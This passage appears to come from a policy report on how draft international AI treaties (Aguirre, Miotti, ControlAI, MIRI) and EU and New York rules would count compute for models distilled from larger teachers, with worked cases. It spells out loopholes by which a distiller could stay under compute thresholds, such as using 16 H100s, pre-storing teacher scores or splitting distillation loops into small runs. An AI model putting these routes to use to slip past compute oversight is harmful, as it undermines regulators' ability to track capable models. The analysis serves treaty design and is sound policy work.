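A distiller who uses a closed model through an API usually cannot find out how much compute went into training it. The problem is worse with several teacher models. Erben and colleagues give the example of UltraFeedback, a training dataset built with 17 models, many of which are closed and have undisclosed training compute.

Counting all or a percentage of the teacher's training compute requires knowing how much was used. A yes-or-no test requires only knowing whether the teacher is above the limit, which its developer could state without revealing by how much. An international body could also keep a list of models above the limit, and a treaty could treat any teacher whose training compute is unknown as above the limit until someone shows otherwise. Distillers would then have a reason to choose teachers whose developers disclose enough to show that they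 are below it.

These replies assume that developers are honest. The hidden teacher that Pistillo and Villalobos describe would never appear on a list, and they acknowledge that the risk depends on how thoroughly authorities check for models that companies keep to themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' own compute figures. None has an independent technical way to check whether anyone has used distillation to get round a threshold. A rule that counts the teacher's compute would depend on such checks more than existing rules do.

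### Small students with little capability

Suppose a company trains a 100-million-parameter model to sort customer complaints, using 1 billion tokens of text from the same large teacher. Training the student takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, but full counting brings the total to 4 × 10^24, which would make the model illegal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing small companies, universities and individual researchers as one advantage of a threshold, and full counting would remove that advantage.

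Drafters could exempt small students, but they would have to define "small" carefully. An exemption for runs below 10^21 FLOP would let Case A through, because the student's fine-tuning falls under that level. If the test also counted the pre-training of any model the distiller started from, Case A would come to 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, while the complaint sorter would stay at 6 × 10^17. An exemption below 10^22 FLOP would then separate the two. It would not cover even a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

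A treaty could combine these conditions. It might prohibit a student if its developer knowingly used more than 100 million tokens from a teacher trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and if the student's own training, including that of its base model, took more than 10^22 FLOP. This would cover both cases but not the complaint sorter, the *s1* experiment or ordinary web text. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested where capability becomes dangerous on either scale.

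A distiller could exploit the exemption by training an exempt student on a large teacher's answers and then using that student to teach a bigger model, whose immediate teacher would be far below the limit. To prevent this, the treaty could treat the student of a prohibited teacher as a prohibited teacher too, even if the student itself is legal. Inspectors would then have to trace each model's ancestry through several generations. The danger might be modest, because a student trained with less than 10^22 FLOP is unlikely to retain much of what a teacher trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP could do.

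## Which draft treaties address distillation?

Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* addresses distillation by adding the teacher's training compute to the student's, but it is a policy proposal with model definitions, not a treaty text. Andrea Miotti's draft treaty for a global compute cap does not mention distillation, but it would ban the use of large teachers. Other drafts limit the size of training runs and probably don't count the teacher's computation.

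A draft that never mentions distillation may still cover it, depending on how it defines training compute. If the definition is broad, the agency that applies the treaty could later decide to count the teacher's compute toward the student's total. But if the definition covers only the student's own training run, the parties would have to amend the treaty to include the teacher's compute.

### Aguirre's rule for distilled models

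Appendix A of Aguirre's March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* gives a method for counting training compute under the essay's broad definition. The method traces the set of computations that could have changed an AI system's output, which Aguirre calls the compute causal graph. An earlier computation counts even if it is unclear whether it had any influence. The tracing stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the input.

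He then applies the method to some common cases:

- For a model trained on human-made data, training compute is the figure that developers usually report.
- For a distilled model, it includes the training of the student and of the larger model that supplied synthetic data or other training input.
- For a fine-tuned model, it is the training compute of the original model, plus the fine-tuning, plus the preparation of the fine-tuning data.
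- Trial models that people train and then reject on their own judgement do not count.

The rule for distilled models mentions only the training of the teacher and student models. However, the general definition includes data preparation, which suggests that the teacher's inference compute also counts. The rule for fine-tuning supports this reading, because generating the teacher's answers is a way of preparing data.

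Case A, the invented example of a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 800,000 answers from a large teacher, falls under both rules:

| Part of the total | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Pre-training of the model that the distiller starts from | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 7.7 × 10^20 |
| Generating those answers | 3 × 10^20 |
| Training of the teacher | 4 × 10^24 |
| Total | 6.9 × 10^24 |

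The distiller's own work accounts for less than 0.02% of the total. Everything else comes from the histories of the two models.

The causal graph also settles some cases that simple addition leaves open. Because the graph is a set of computations, each one should count only once, so if two teachers share a base model, the student's total includes that model's pre-training once. If a teacher keeps training after the student has finished learning from it, the later training is excluded because it cannot have affected the student. A company also could not pass off a secret teacher as a rejected trial model, because the teacher's output went into the student. Aguirre does not state any of these results, but they follow from his definitions.

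Text from the web is harder to handle. Because doubtful influences count, one unedited chatbot answer in a web collection could make the chatbot's model a teacher. Aguirre's exception for human changes covers only text that someone has significantly rewritten, and he doesn't define how much rewriting is significant.

A distiller could try to exploit that exception by paying people to edit the teacher's answers. At five minutes each, editing Case A's 800,000 answers would take about 67,000 hours, or 33 people working for a year, which a large company could afford. Editing a set of 1,000 examples like the one in *s1* would take one person about two weeks. A sensible regulator would probably not accept light editing as a significant change, but the definition would need to rule it out.

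Aguirre notes that the Frontier Model Forum's guidelines are less precise than his and count less of the compute. He offers his own counting method as an example, and wants a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to write the detailed rules before international bodies take them up. Negotiators could therefore accept his limits but end up with rules that count less of the compute than his method does.

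### What Aguirre's limits would allow

Aguirre's limits start at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. He chose the training limit to be larger than the compute of any model trained by March 2025. Case A's total is about 145 times lower than that limit, and Case B, the 10-billion-parameter student pre-trained with a teacher's scores, comes to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Both would be legal even if all the compute were counted.

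With a limit this high, a student will usually be legal if its teacher is. A teacher trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP leaves 10^26 FLOP for the distillation, which is over 100 times what training the student in Case B takes. The rule does more in other situations:

- *A teacher above the limit.* All its students are above the limit too, however small they are.
- *Several teachers.* Two separately trained teachers with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each are legal, but a student that learns from both has a total of more than 1.2 × 10^27.
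- *Repeated distillation.* If a developer starts with a model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP and spends 5 × 10^25 on each round, the eleventh round goes over the limit.

The rule therefore makes it hard to build beyond the permitted frontier by distillation, but does little to stop the capabilities of legal models from spreading. This fits Aguirre's aim of preventing superintelligence while letting companies continue to make useful tools. He mentions small, specialised models distilled from larger ones as an existing trend towards such tools.

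The essay's main text applies the first limit to the total compute behind any output of a model, while the example in Appendix B applies it to training. The main text's version is broader. Under it, if a small model queries a large one each time it answers a question, the large model's training counts towards the answer, even though the small model has learned nothing from it.

The inference limit would hardly slow distillation. Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP per second with about 1,000 H100 chips doing inference, so his limit corresponds to about 100,000 chips. At that limit, a teacher model could generate all the answers for Case A in three seconds and score the text for Case B in about three hours. The limit is meant to stop AI systems from operating too quickly, not to prevent distillation.

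Aguirre's lower thresholds would affect more distillers than his outright limits. Developers would have to report the total compute of every model above 10^25 FLOP. Neither case reaches that figure, but both would if the teacher had used ten times as much training compute. He also proposes strict liability for advanced systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, meaning their developers would be responsible for harm without proof of fault. Models whose total compute is at most a tenth of the limits would be exempt, but a student of a teacher trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not qualify. Weak, narrow or passive systems could also be exempt, so a company that distils a small model to sort customer complaints would be unlikely to face strict liability.

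His plan also includes a possible way to handle closed models, whose training compute is secret. At first, developers would report good-faith estimates, but eventually each output would carry a cryptographically verified total of the FLOP behind it. A distiller who collected a teacher's answers would then receive the teacher's compute figure with them. This would work only if the chips had suitable security features and the developer used those chips for all of the teacher's training.

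The limits would reach the rest of the world in stages. The United States would first ask companies to pause runs that might exceed the training limit, then set up its own licensing. It would negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that can make advanced chips. The resulting agency could lower the limits to make up for better algorithms. If the agency lowered the training limit to 10^24 FLOP, Cases A and B would become illegal under his way of counting.

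### Miotti's cap on compute

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a full treaty text. Article II sets a Moratorium Threshold of 10^24 FLOP and a Danger Threshold of 10^21 FLOP. States would prohibit AI systems above the Moratorium Threshold and regulate those between the two. Both thresholds depend on "the compute required to develop artificial intelligence systems", and the articles on definitions and general obligations do not mention distillation.

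That phrase could be read to include the teacher's compute. Article I defines compute as the processing power and other electronic resources used to train, validate, deploy and run AI models. Running a teacher to produce training data therefore counts as compute, and the distiller does it to develop the student. The argument for including the compute used to train the teacher is weaker, because the purpose of that training was to develop a different system. But the student could not have learned from the teacher without it, so it was arguably "required" as well.

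International courts interpret a treaty's words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose. The purpose of Miotti's draft favours the broad reading, since Article II describes the thresholds as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and the compute used to train a student model is a poor proxy for what that model can do. The context favours the narrow reading. Article IV gives the example of stopping a training run before or just after it crosses the Moratorium Threshold, which suggests that only the FLOP of a single run count. The text does not settle the question, and a distiller would have a respectable case for the narrow reading.

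How compute is counted hardly matters for new distillation from a large teacher, because Article II prohibits developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using systems above the Moratorium Threshold. It makes no exception for models that already exist. The teacher in Cases A and B took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so nobody in a member state could legally run it. Case A's starting model, at 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would also be illegal. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets people keep using such models.

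This would restrict a teacher's outputs much more than any limit on API customers. People would have to give up models they already use, including open-weight ones on their own machines. Miotti would have states report large concentrations of advanced chips and allow checks for secret ones. That could work against big data centres, but inspectors looking for large sites would struggle to detect Case A. Its computation would take 16 H100s about 19 hours at full theoretical speed, or one to four days at normal speeds.

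The counting method still matters for students that already exist when the treaty takes effect. Qwen3-4B took an estimated 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP to pre-train, just below the Moratorium Threshold. If its teacher was Qwen3-32B, at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, its total under the broad reading is about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. People would have to delete the teacher under either reading, but they would have to delete the student only under the broad one.

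Which reading applies also matters when the teacher is legal. A teacher trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP and a student trained with 3 × 10^23 FLOP are each below the threshold, but together they exceed it. Only the broad reading would prohibit the student.

Most such student models would still face regulation, because training even a 1.5-billion-parameter model can take over 100 times the compute of the Danger Threshold. States would have to make their developers follow safeguards. Miotti's examples include risk assessments and outside audits. A state could use these rules to make developers disclose which teacher models they used, but the treaty does not require it to.

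The treaty also lets its members respond if distillation makes the thresholds too high. Miotti defines an algorithmic improvement as an advance that reduces the compute, data, time or cost needed to develop advanced AI, or that improves its capabilities. Better distillation methods fit that definition. Article III provides for a review of the thresholds at least once a year, because dangerous AI is expected to need less compute as techniques improve. Members could therefore lower the thresholds for everyone instead of deciding how to count a teacher model's compute. They could also act on a model's capabilities, because Article II prohibits human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of training compute.

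Article I's definition of FLOP could weaken the cap more than distillation does. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers normally do most of the arithmetic in large training runs at 16 bits or fewer. Read literally, the definition would exclude most of that arithmetic for both teacher and student models. Drafters could easily fix this by including lower-precision operations.

### A ban on AI that improves AI

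*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Its executive summary proposes national laws and institutions, then an international system to keep the restrictions in place, and finally research into AI that people can control. The summary mentions neither distillation nor a compute limit. But one of the plan's conditions is that AI systems must not improve other AI systems, which could cover distillation directly.

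A policy brief from ControlAI lists the same condition among the capabilities that a regulator would prohibit. The regulator could withdraw the licences of a developer that broke a prohibition, delete its AI systems and pursue criminal charges.

In the discussion after the plan was announced, its writers explained that the condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than coded by people. One reader objected that this still covers nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT, because developers find the weights of such models by optimisation. If so, the teacher and student models in distillation would both be found systems.

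It is less clear whether the teacher "improves" the student. In a broad sense it does, since the student performs better after training on the teacher's answers. In a narrower sense, people improve the student and use the teacher as a tool, because they choose the prompts, filter the answers and start the training. Under that reading, the ban might apply only to an AI system that does AI research by itself. The claim that the ban covers distillation is therefore a disputable inference from the ordinary meaning of "improve".

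The broad version would avoid most of the accounting problems because it does not depend on FLOP. But it would apply at every scale, including to the company that distils a model to sort complaints, and it might also cover the use of one model to filter or grade another's training data. Another reader warned that the condition would be too unpopular to implement or, if the writers weakened it, would achieve little. This seems right for distillation, because a version lenient enough for ordinary businesses would need a threshold for what counts as a serious improvement, which would bring back much of the difficulty that the ban avoids.

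### Drafts that limit training runs

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI about the danger of superintelligence. Its *Article IV* lets anyone in a member state carry out a training run of less than 10^22 FLOP without approval from the treaty's agency, the ISIA. A state that discovers a run above the treaty's thresholds must report it and halt it until the ISIA allows it to continue.

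The wording suggests that the treaty counts each run separately. The teacher's training was an earlier run, and generating text is not a training run in the ordinary sense. On that reading, Case A's fine-tuning uses less than a tenth of the compute allowed without approval. Adding the teacher's inference compute would raise this only to about a ninth. A distiller would be better placed than under Miotti's treaty, because they could rely on an express permission for small runs and not just on the absence of a prohibition.

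The agency could perhaps still add distillation from models above the limit to the draft's list of dangerous AI activities, which its work may extend or modify. The draft's definition of these activities already includes steps that come before the creation of a superintelligence. The agency can also allow exceptions to the training limits, by a two-thirds vote of its executive council, for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. If it began to count a teacher model's training compute towards its student's total, it could use these exceptions to exempt harmless student models.

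*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty in which crossing the compute threshold triggers oversight instead of a ban. If a student model's total left out the compute used to train its teacher, the student might escape oversight despite having similar abilities.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft agreement also bases the thresholds on training FLOP. In the comparison below, entries marked "inferred" depend on a reading of definitions rather than an explicit rule about teacher models.

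| Draft | Teacher training compute counted | Teacher inference compute counted | Teacher's outputs restricted | Distillation named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | Yes, in full | Yes (inferred from the inclusion of data preparation) | Only for teachers above the limits, whose operation is prohibited | Yes, in Appendix A |
| Miotti | Open: the text supports both readings (inferred) | Open, with a stronger case for counting it (inferred) | Yes for teachers above 10^24 FLOP, because nobody may possess or use them | No; the definitions are silent |
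| *A Narrow Path*, executive summary and condition on AI improving AI | No compute limit in the summary | No compute limit in the summary | Possibly, if training on a model's outputs counts as AI improving AI (inferred) | Not in the summary |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, permission for runs below 10^22 FLOP | Probably excluded, as an earlier run (inferred) | Probably excluded, as it is not training (inferred) | Not by this provision | Not in this provision |
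| MIRI, Article II thresholds | Probably excluded, as the thresholds concern FLOP used in training (inferred) | Unclear: "used in training" could include it (inferred) | Not by the thresholds; existing models stay in use | Not in the summary of the thresholds |

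## What would the MIRI draft agreement allow a distiller to do?

The agreement would let a distiller fine-tune an existing model on a large teacher's answers without reporting it. Pre-training a new student on a teacher's output would be much harder, because American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve the run and could look at its data. The articles on training, chips, research and reviews do not mention distillation, and neither do the appendices on phasing in the agreement and locating chips.

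MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the agreement in November 2025 and later revised it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe that the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today, but that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could make it less effective.

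### What the thresholds count

Article IV sets different rules for training runs of different sizes. The last column shows how much text a distiller could use at each level to train a model with 32 billion parameters.

| Training run | Rule | Most text for a 32-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | 52 billion tokens |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval needed | 520 billion tokens |
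| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval needed for pre-training; post-training prohibited | 5.2 trillion tokens |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited | |

An international staff, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), applies these rules. It answers to an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China.

Article II defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters. The earlier version of the agreement, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "iterative self-play" among its examples. Writing answers for a student does not change any model's parameters, so the teacher's inference compute appears not to count, and the teacher's own training was an earlier run.

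The definition is harder to apply when the teacher and student run together. In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at each problem are part of the process that updates it, so the FLOP used to generate them plausibly count. By the same reasoning, a teacher that scores the student's answers during on-policy distillation takes part in optimising the student, while a teacher that wrote its own answers a month earlier does not. Whether to count the teacher's FLOP makes no difference to Case A, but it could decide whether Case B is legal.

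The definitions also treat any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. The drafters' notes on Article IV give the reason for a separate limit on post-training. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. The drafters saw no feasible way to stop people from using these models, but thought governments could prevent large modifications to them.

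All of these models are possible teachers. MIRI names two that are slightly above the limit, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Both are open-weight. More will follow, because the exemption covers every model that exists when the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years after it set the thresholds. Introducing the agreement in stages, as Appendix C suggests, would give developers more time to train teachers.

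### Case A: fine-tuning an existing model

Case A fine-tunes an existing model on a large teacher's answers, so it counts as post-training. It uses far less compute than the reporting threshold, even including the teacher's inference compute. If only the student's compute counts, the distiller could train on about 10 million answers of the same length before having to report anything.

The distiller could also keep its hardware outside the monitoring system by using no more than 16 H100s. Article V requires governments to move a set of chips into a declared facility only if it has more capacity than that. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small company could afford. Their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes would hold a teacher as large as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, at one byte per parameter.

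The drafters assume that such chips run at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic, which equals their full speed for 16-bit arithmetic. At that rate, the fine-tuning would take about half a day.

Lower limits would not help much. The drafters consider cutting the cluster limit to 8 H100s, but Case A's fine-tuning would still take only 27 hours on 8 H100s. To make the distiller report the run, the CTB would have to lower the reporting threshold more than tenfold, to what a single H100 can supply in nine days. The drafters' timetable for registering clusters ends in the second year with clusters of 16 H100s and does not cover single chips.

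The post-training limit is based on the assumption that a large change to a model takes a lot of compute, which is often true of reinforcement learning. The invented teacher's reinforcement learning took about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so Article IV would prohibit anyone from repeating it on an existing model. Case A could pass on much of the resulting skill in mathematics and programming with nearly 900 times less compute. The limit would therefore make it hard to produce a new reasoning model by reinforcement learning at that scale, but leave it easy to copy an existing one.

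The student model can also be large. Fine-tuning a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters on the same answers takes 8.9 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still far below the reporting threshold. A distiller could therefore start with one of the strongest open-weight models and train it on answers from a stronger closed model.

It is unclear whether the agreement would treat repeated distillation as one training run or many. The student compute for the 1,160 rounds considered earlier would total just under the post-training limit. If "iterative self-play" includes such a loop, all the rounds count as a single run, which would need approval and would exceed the limit if the teacher's scoring were also counted. If each round is a separate run, each uses less than a hundredth of the compute at which reporting starts, so the developer never has to report the loop.

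### Case B: pre-training a new student

In Case B, where a teacher scores all of a new student's pre-training text, training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just within the limit. At the drafters' assumed speed, this would take nearly two years on 16 H100s, so the distiller would realistically need a larger cluster in a declared facility. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 11 days.

If the teacher's scoring is part of the run, the run totals 2 × 10^24 FLOP and Article IV prohibits it. The distiller could try to avoid this by scoring the text beforehand and storing the scores. Keeping the ten highest scores for each token, at about five bytes each, would take 750 terabytes, which is practical for a data centre. Alternatively, the distiller could halve the text to about 7.5 trillion tokens, which would keep the student's and teacher's combined compute within the limit.

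The agreement would also let the distiller use most of the chips in a data centre for the teacher. Article VII allows the CTB to restrict the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them efficiently. The drafters' notes treat running old models as a permitted use. Chips with restricted connections could still generate or score training data, and only training the student would need a fully connected cluster.

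Case B still needs approval, which gives inspectors more control than the FLOP limit alone would. Before the run begins, the distiller's government must send the CTB all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must be at the site and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV does not limit their reasons. Either side could therefore reject Case B because of its teacher, even though no rule forbids distillation. Stored scores would make the teacher's role obvious, since ordinary text does not include probabilities.

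The inspectors must also check that the run uses only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, which the CTB maintains. MIRI expects that monitored runs could use algorithms that predate the agreement, and that inspectors would flag newer ones. By that test, distillation should qualify, because Hinton and colleagues described it in 2015. But the CTB could leave distillation off the list, or allow it only with teachers trained on less than 10^24 FLOP. Such a restriction would be the simplest way to control Case B under the existing text, but it wouldn't affect Case A, because the whitelist doesn't apply below 10^22 FLOP.

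Once training has started, the CTB can ask for saved copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if they show worrying abilities. Article XIII also lets it test the finished student and use the results to decide whether the thresholds need to change. These powers depend on what a model can do, so they work as well when a student gained its abilities from a teacher. Testing a student like Qwen3-4B would show the CTB how much a run below 10^24 FLOP can achieve. But Article XIII covers only declared training, so the CTB could not require tests of the student in Case A.

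### Could the research rules cover distillation?

Article VIII restricts research that would make material progress towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. One clause covers improvements in training general-purpose models that would significantly raise their capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed to develop them. Another covers training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds in Article IV".

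A new distillation method could fall under either clause. If someone achieved another tenfold saving like the Qwen team's after the agreement took effect, the CTB could reasonably call it dramatic. A method invented to keep training runs under the thresholds would fit the second clause more clearly.

However, using a known method is not research in the ordinary sense, and Case A uses one that DeepSeek and others have already published. It would also be hard to argue that anyone optimised this method for evasion, since companies use it to make models cheaper to run. The research rules could stop distillation from becoming more efficient, but it is already efficient enough for Case A.

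The notes on Article VIII describe a broader ban than the article itself, covering all research that might make AI models more efficient to train, whether or not the effect is significant or dramatic. The CTB's Research Controls division interprets the categories and can change them, so it could adopt the broader view. A company might then need permission to compare two ways of filtering a teacher's answers, although it could still use whichever filter it already had.

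The definitions come closest to mentioning distillation in Article II(19), which includes "data generation" in its list of methods that developers use to create frontier models. In the earlier version, Article VIII restricts any improvement to those methods that would make models more capable or their development more efficient, so it would cover research into better ways of producing teacher data.

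The revised Article VIII(1) no longer uses the defined term, so "data generation" has no direct effect there. It now refers to methods for training general-purpose AI systems, which might still include data generation. But even the earlier wording restricts only improving the method, so neither version restricts a distiller who simply has a teacher model write 800,000 answers.

Article I bars activities that materially advance towards superintelligence, but only activities "as described in this Agreement", which refers back to the later articles. If those articles permit Case A, Article I is a weak basis for prohibiting it.

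### Changing the rules or restricting APIs

The CTB could bring distillation under the agreement without a formal amendment. Article XIV lets it change specific definitions, including those relevant to Article IV, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes the change. The CTB could use this power to count the teacher's compute towards the student's training run, but the count would have to include the teacher's training compute to cover Case A.

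In an emergency, the head of the CTB can act alone for 30 days, but only to change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research, so the head cannot redefine a training run. Lowering the thresholds quickly would affect all AI training, including runs without a teacher.

Only one passage in the notes deals with access to a model's answers. Article VI prevents countries outside the agreement from buying AI chips freely, but lets them rent chips in member countries under CTB monitoring. The notes suggest that members could go further and ban non-members from renting chips or using AI models through APIs.

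An API ban of this kind would stop a distiller in a non-member country from openly collecting answers from a closed model in a member country. It would not affect distillers in member countries or anyone with an open-weight teacher. The notes list it as an optional measure, and Article VI does not require it. Without the ban, a distiller from a non-member country could rent monitored chips for Case A, because the monitors would check for violations of Article IV and find none.

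The agreement also doesn't clearly cover a teacher model trained in a non-member country after the agreement takes effect. Article IV prohibits members from training a model above the limit, but contains no general ban on using one. Miotti's treaty would prohibit possessing or using such a model.

### How the earlier version differs

The two versions have the same FLOP thresholds, so Case A needs no approval under either. They differ in how closely officials would examine larger runs and in who could change the rules.

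| | Earlier version | Revised agreement | What it means for a distiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Silence for 30 days counts as approval, unless the agency asks for more time | American and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing | Case B could begin by default only under the earlier version |
| Training data | The agency gets supervised access | The same, and the data must be part of the report | Officials should see the teacher's data earlier |
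| Permitted methods | No whitelist | Only methods on the whitelist | Only the revised agreement lets officials exclude distillation in this way |
| Restricted research | Any improvement in methods for creating frontier models, including data generation, that would raise capability or efficiency | Mainly improvements with a significant or dramatic effect | The earlier version restricts more work on better distillation |
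| Lasting changes to technical rules | Majority of a 15-member council | No veto by the United States, China or any later council member | One country could block a new rule on teachers |

The revised agreement is therefore stricter about Case B and more lenient about distillation research. Its approval process would also make legal distillation depend on relations between the United States and China. Either government could refuse to approve a student model from the other country's companies, even if the company had followed every rule.

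The earlier version also requires developers to count FLOP as either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. A distiller therefore could not bring a run under the limit by switching to 8-bit operations.

### Why the drafters might accept this

The drafters probably know about the problem, because MIRI's explanation of the thresholds cites two papers that discuss distillation (Casper and colleagues; Pistillo and Villalobos) for unresolved questions about counting FLOP. The explanation doesn't discuss distillation, so the reply that follows is an inference from the aims it describes.

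MIRI's main aim is to prevent superintelligence, and a student that only copies part of an existing model's ability would add little to that danger. To stop Case A, officials would have to monitor very small clusters or even single chips, and the drafters object to monitoring consumer computers on moral and practical grounds. They could reasonably accept the spread of existing abilities in exchange for a less intrusive agreement.

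This reply is persuasive for ordinary copying, but it depends on how capable the teacher models are. MIRI judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. It also thought it plausible that AI systems could carry out frontier AI research on their own within a couple of years. If such systems existed before the agreement took effect, it would be legal to use them as teachers, and small fine-tuning runs could spread part of their research ability to many people. That would make the ban on AI research harder to enforce.

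The reply is also weaker if students can surpass their teachers. The drafters say that innovations that make much better use of inference or fine-tuning would pose a major risk to the agreement, perhaps with little warning. A successful distillation loop would be one such innovation. If each round counted as a separate run, the CTB would get no reports of the loop and would have to learn about it from intelligence services or whistleblowers.

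The drafters accept that controls on training would not be enough if an existing model could cause catastrophic harm just by running. Governments would then have to control inference too, and the drafters expect that to take more invasive measures. Such controls could also cover a teacher that writes or scores a student's training data, because writing and scoring data are both inference.

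## What wording do existing laws offer?

Existing laws offer two ways to deal with distilled models. The European Commission adds the compute used to generate a student's training data to the student's total. The 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act covered some students simply because it covered their teacher, but New York repealed that clause in March 2026. Neither wording covers Case A, the fine-tuning of an existing model on a large teacher's answers, so drafters who borrowed either one would have to change it.

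### The European Union counts the teacher's answers

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what counts towards the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

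As a general rule, developers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". An annex applies this to distillation:

- Teacher inference compute counts if the synthetic data "is not publicly accessible". A developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100.
- Compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public data.
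- Teacher training compute does not count. The list of exclusions names "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".
- If a developer starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights counts.

For Case A, the total is about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly all of it from the base model's pre-training. That is less than a third of the threshold, so the Commission would not presume high-impact capabilities. Generating the teacher's answers accounts for about 0.01% of the total, and this compute is not counted if someone has already published the answers.

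The exception for public data matters more in Case B, where a teacher scores a new student's pre-training text. If the developer put the stored scores online, a literal reading of the exception would exclude the teacher's share of the compute and bring the total just under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's reason for the exception doesn't apply to a developer who made the data and knows where it came from. A treaty could limit the exception to data that neither the developer nor anyone acting for it generated.

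In repeated distillation, earlier compute carries forward only if the developer keeps training the same weights.

Under a separate test, someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the original model's training compute, which is about 1,250 times what Case A's fine-tuning takes. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifications reach this level only in exceptional circumstances. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change a model significantly, but distillation can do so with far less compute, as DeepSeek's student models showed.

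A company that distils its own covered model might owe the same duties for the smaller version. The Commission treats whatever a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model, and names distillation as one technique that blurs the boundaries between models. This may explain why Technology's Legal Edge reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute towards a distilled variant. The annex contradicts that reading for an outside distiller, because it expressly leaves out the parent model's training.

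### New York's clause on distilled models

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" whose own compute cost exceeded $5 million. The act did not require developers to add the teacher's FLOP to the student's, and Pistillo and Villalobos also recommend against requiring this.

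Case A would not have met this definition, because its teacher was trained with only 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The $5 million floor would have excluded the student even if its teacher had been much larger. The act measured the cost of the final training run at American cloud prices. If an H100 costs $3 an hour and runs at 40% of its full speed, Case A's fine-tuning costs about $1,600 and training the student in Case B costs $1.9 million. At that rate, $5 million buys about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice what MIRI's draft allows for a whole training run. As computing gets cheaper, the same floor would exempt larger students.

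The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Fine-tuning on a teacher's text clearly qualifies as supervised learning. On-policy distillation is less certain to qualify, because the student learns from rewards for its own text. A method in which the teacher only judges answers fits the definition even less well.

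The size comparison would also leave some student models uncovered. In the Thinking Machines Lab experiment, the teacher and student both had 8 billion parameters, so neither was larger. The act did not specify whether to count all of a mixture-of-experts teacher's parameters or only the active ones.

The condition about capabilities usefully excludes a small model that only sorts customer complaints. It is hard to apply to a student like DeepSeek's, which came close to its teacher in mathematics but gained almost none of the teacher's regional knowledge. The clause also did not cover a student's student, because the teacher had to qualify as a frontier model through its own training run.

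In *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm BurgherGray objected that the clause would burden start-ups. In its example, a company with $30 million in capital spends $5 million on distillation and must then write safety plans for disasters that kill or seriously injure 100 people. The 2025 text doesn't seem to support this, because its duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The objection would be stronger against a treaty, since a ban on dangerous student models would have to apply to small companies too.

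### The wording that replaced it

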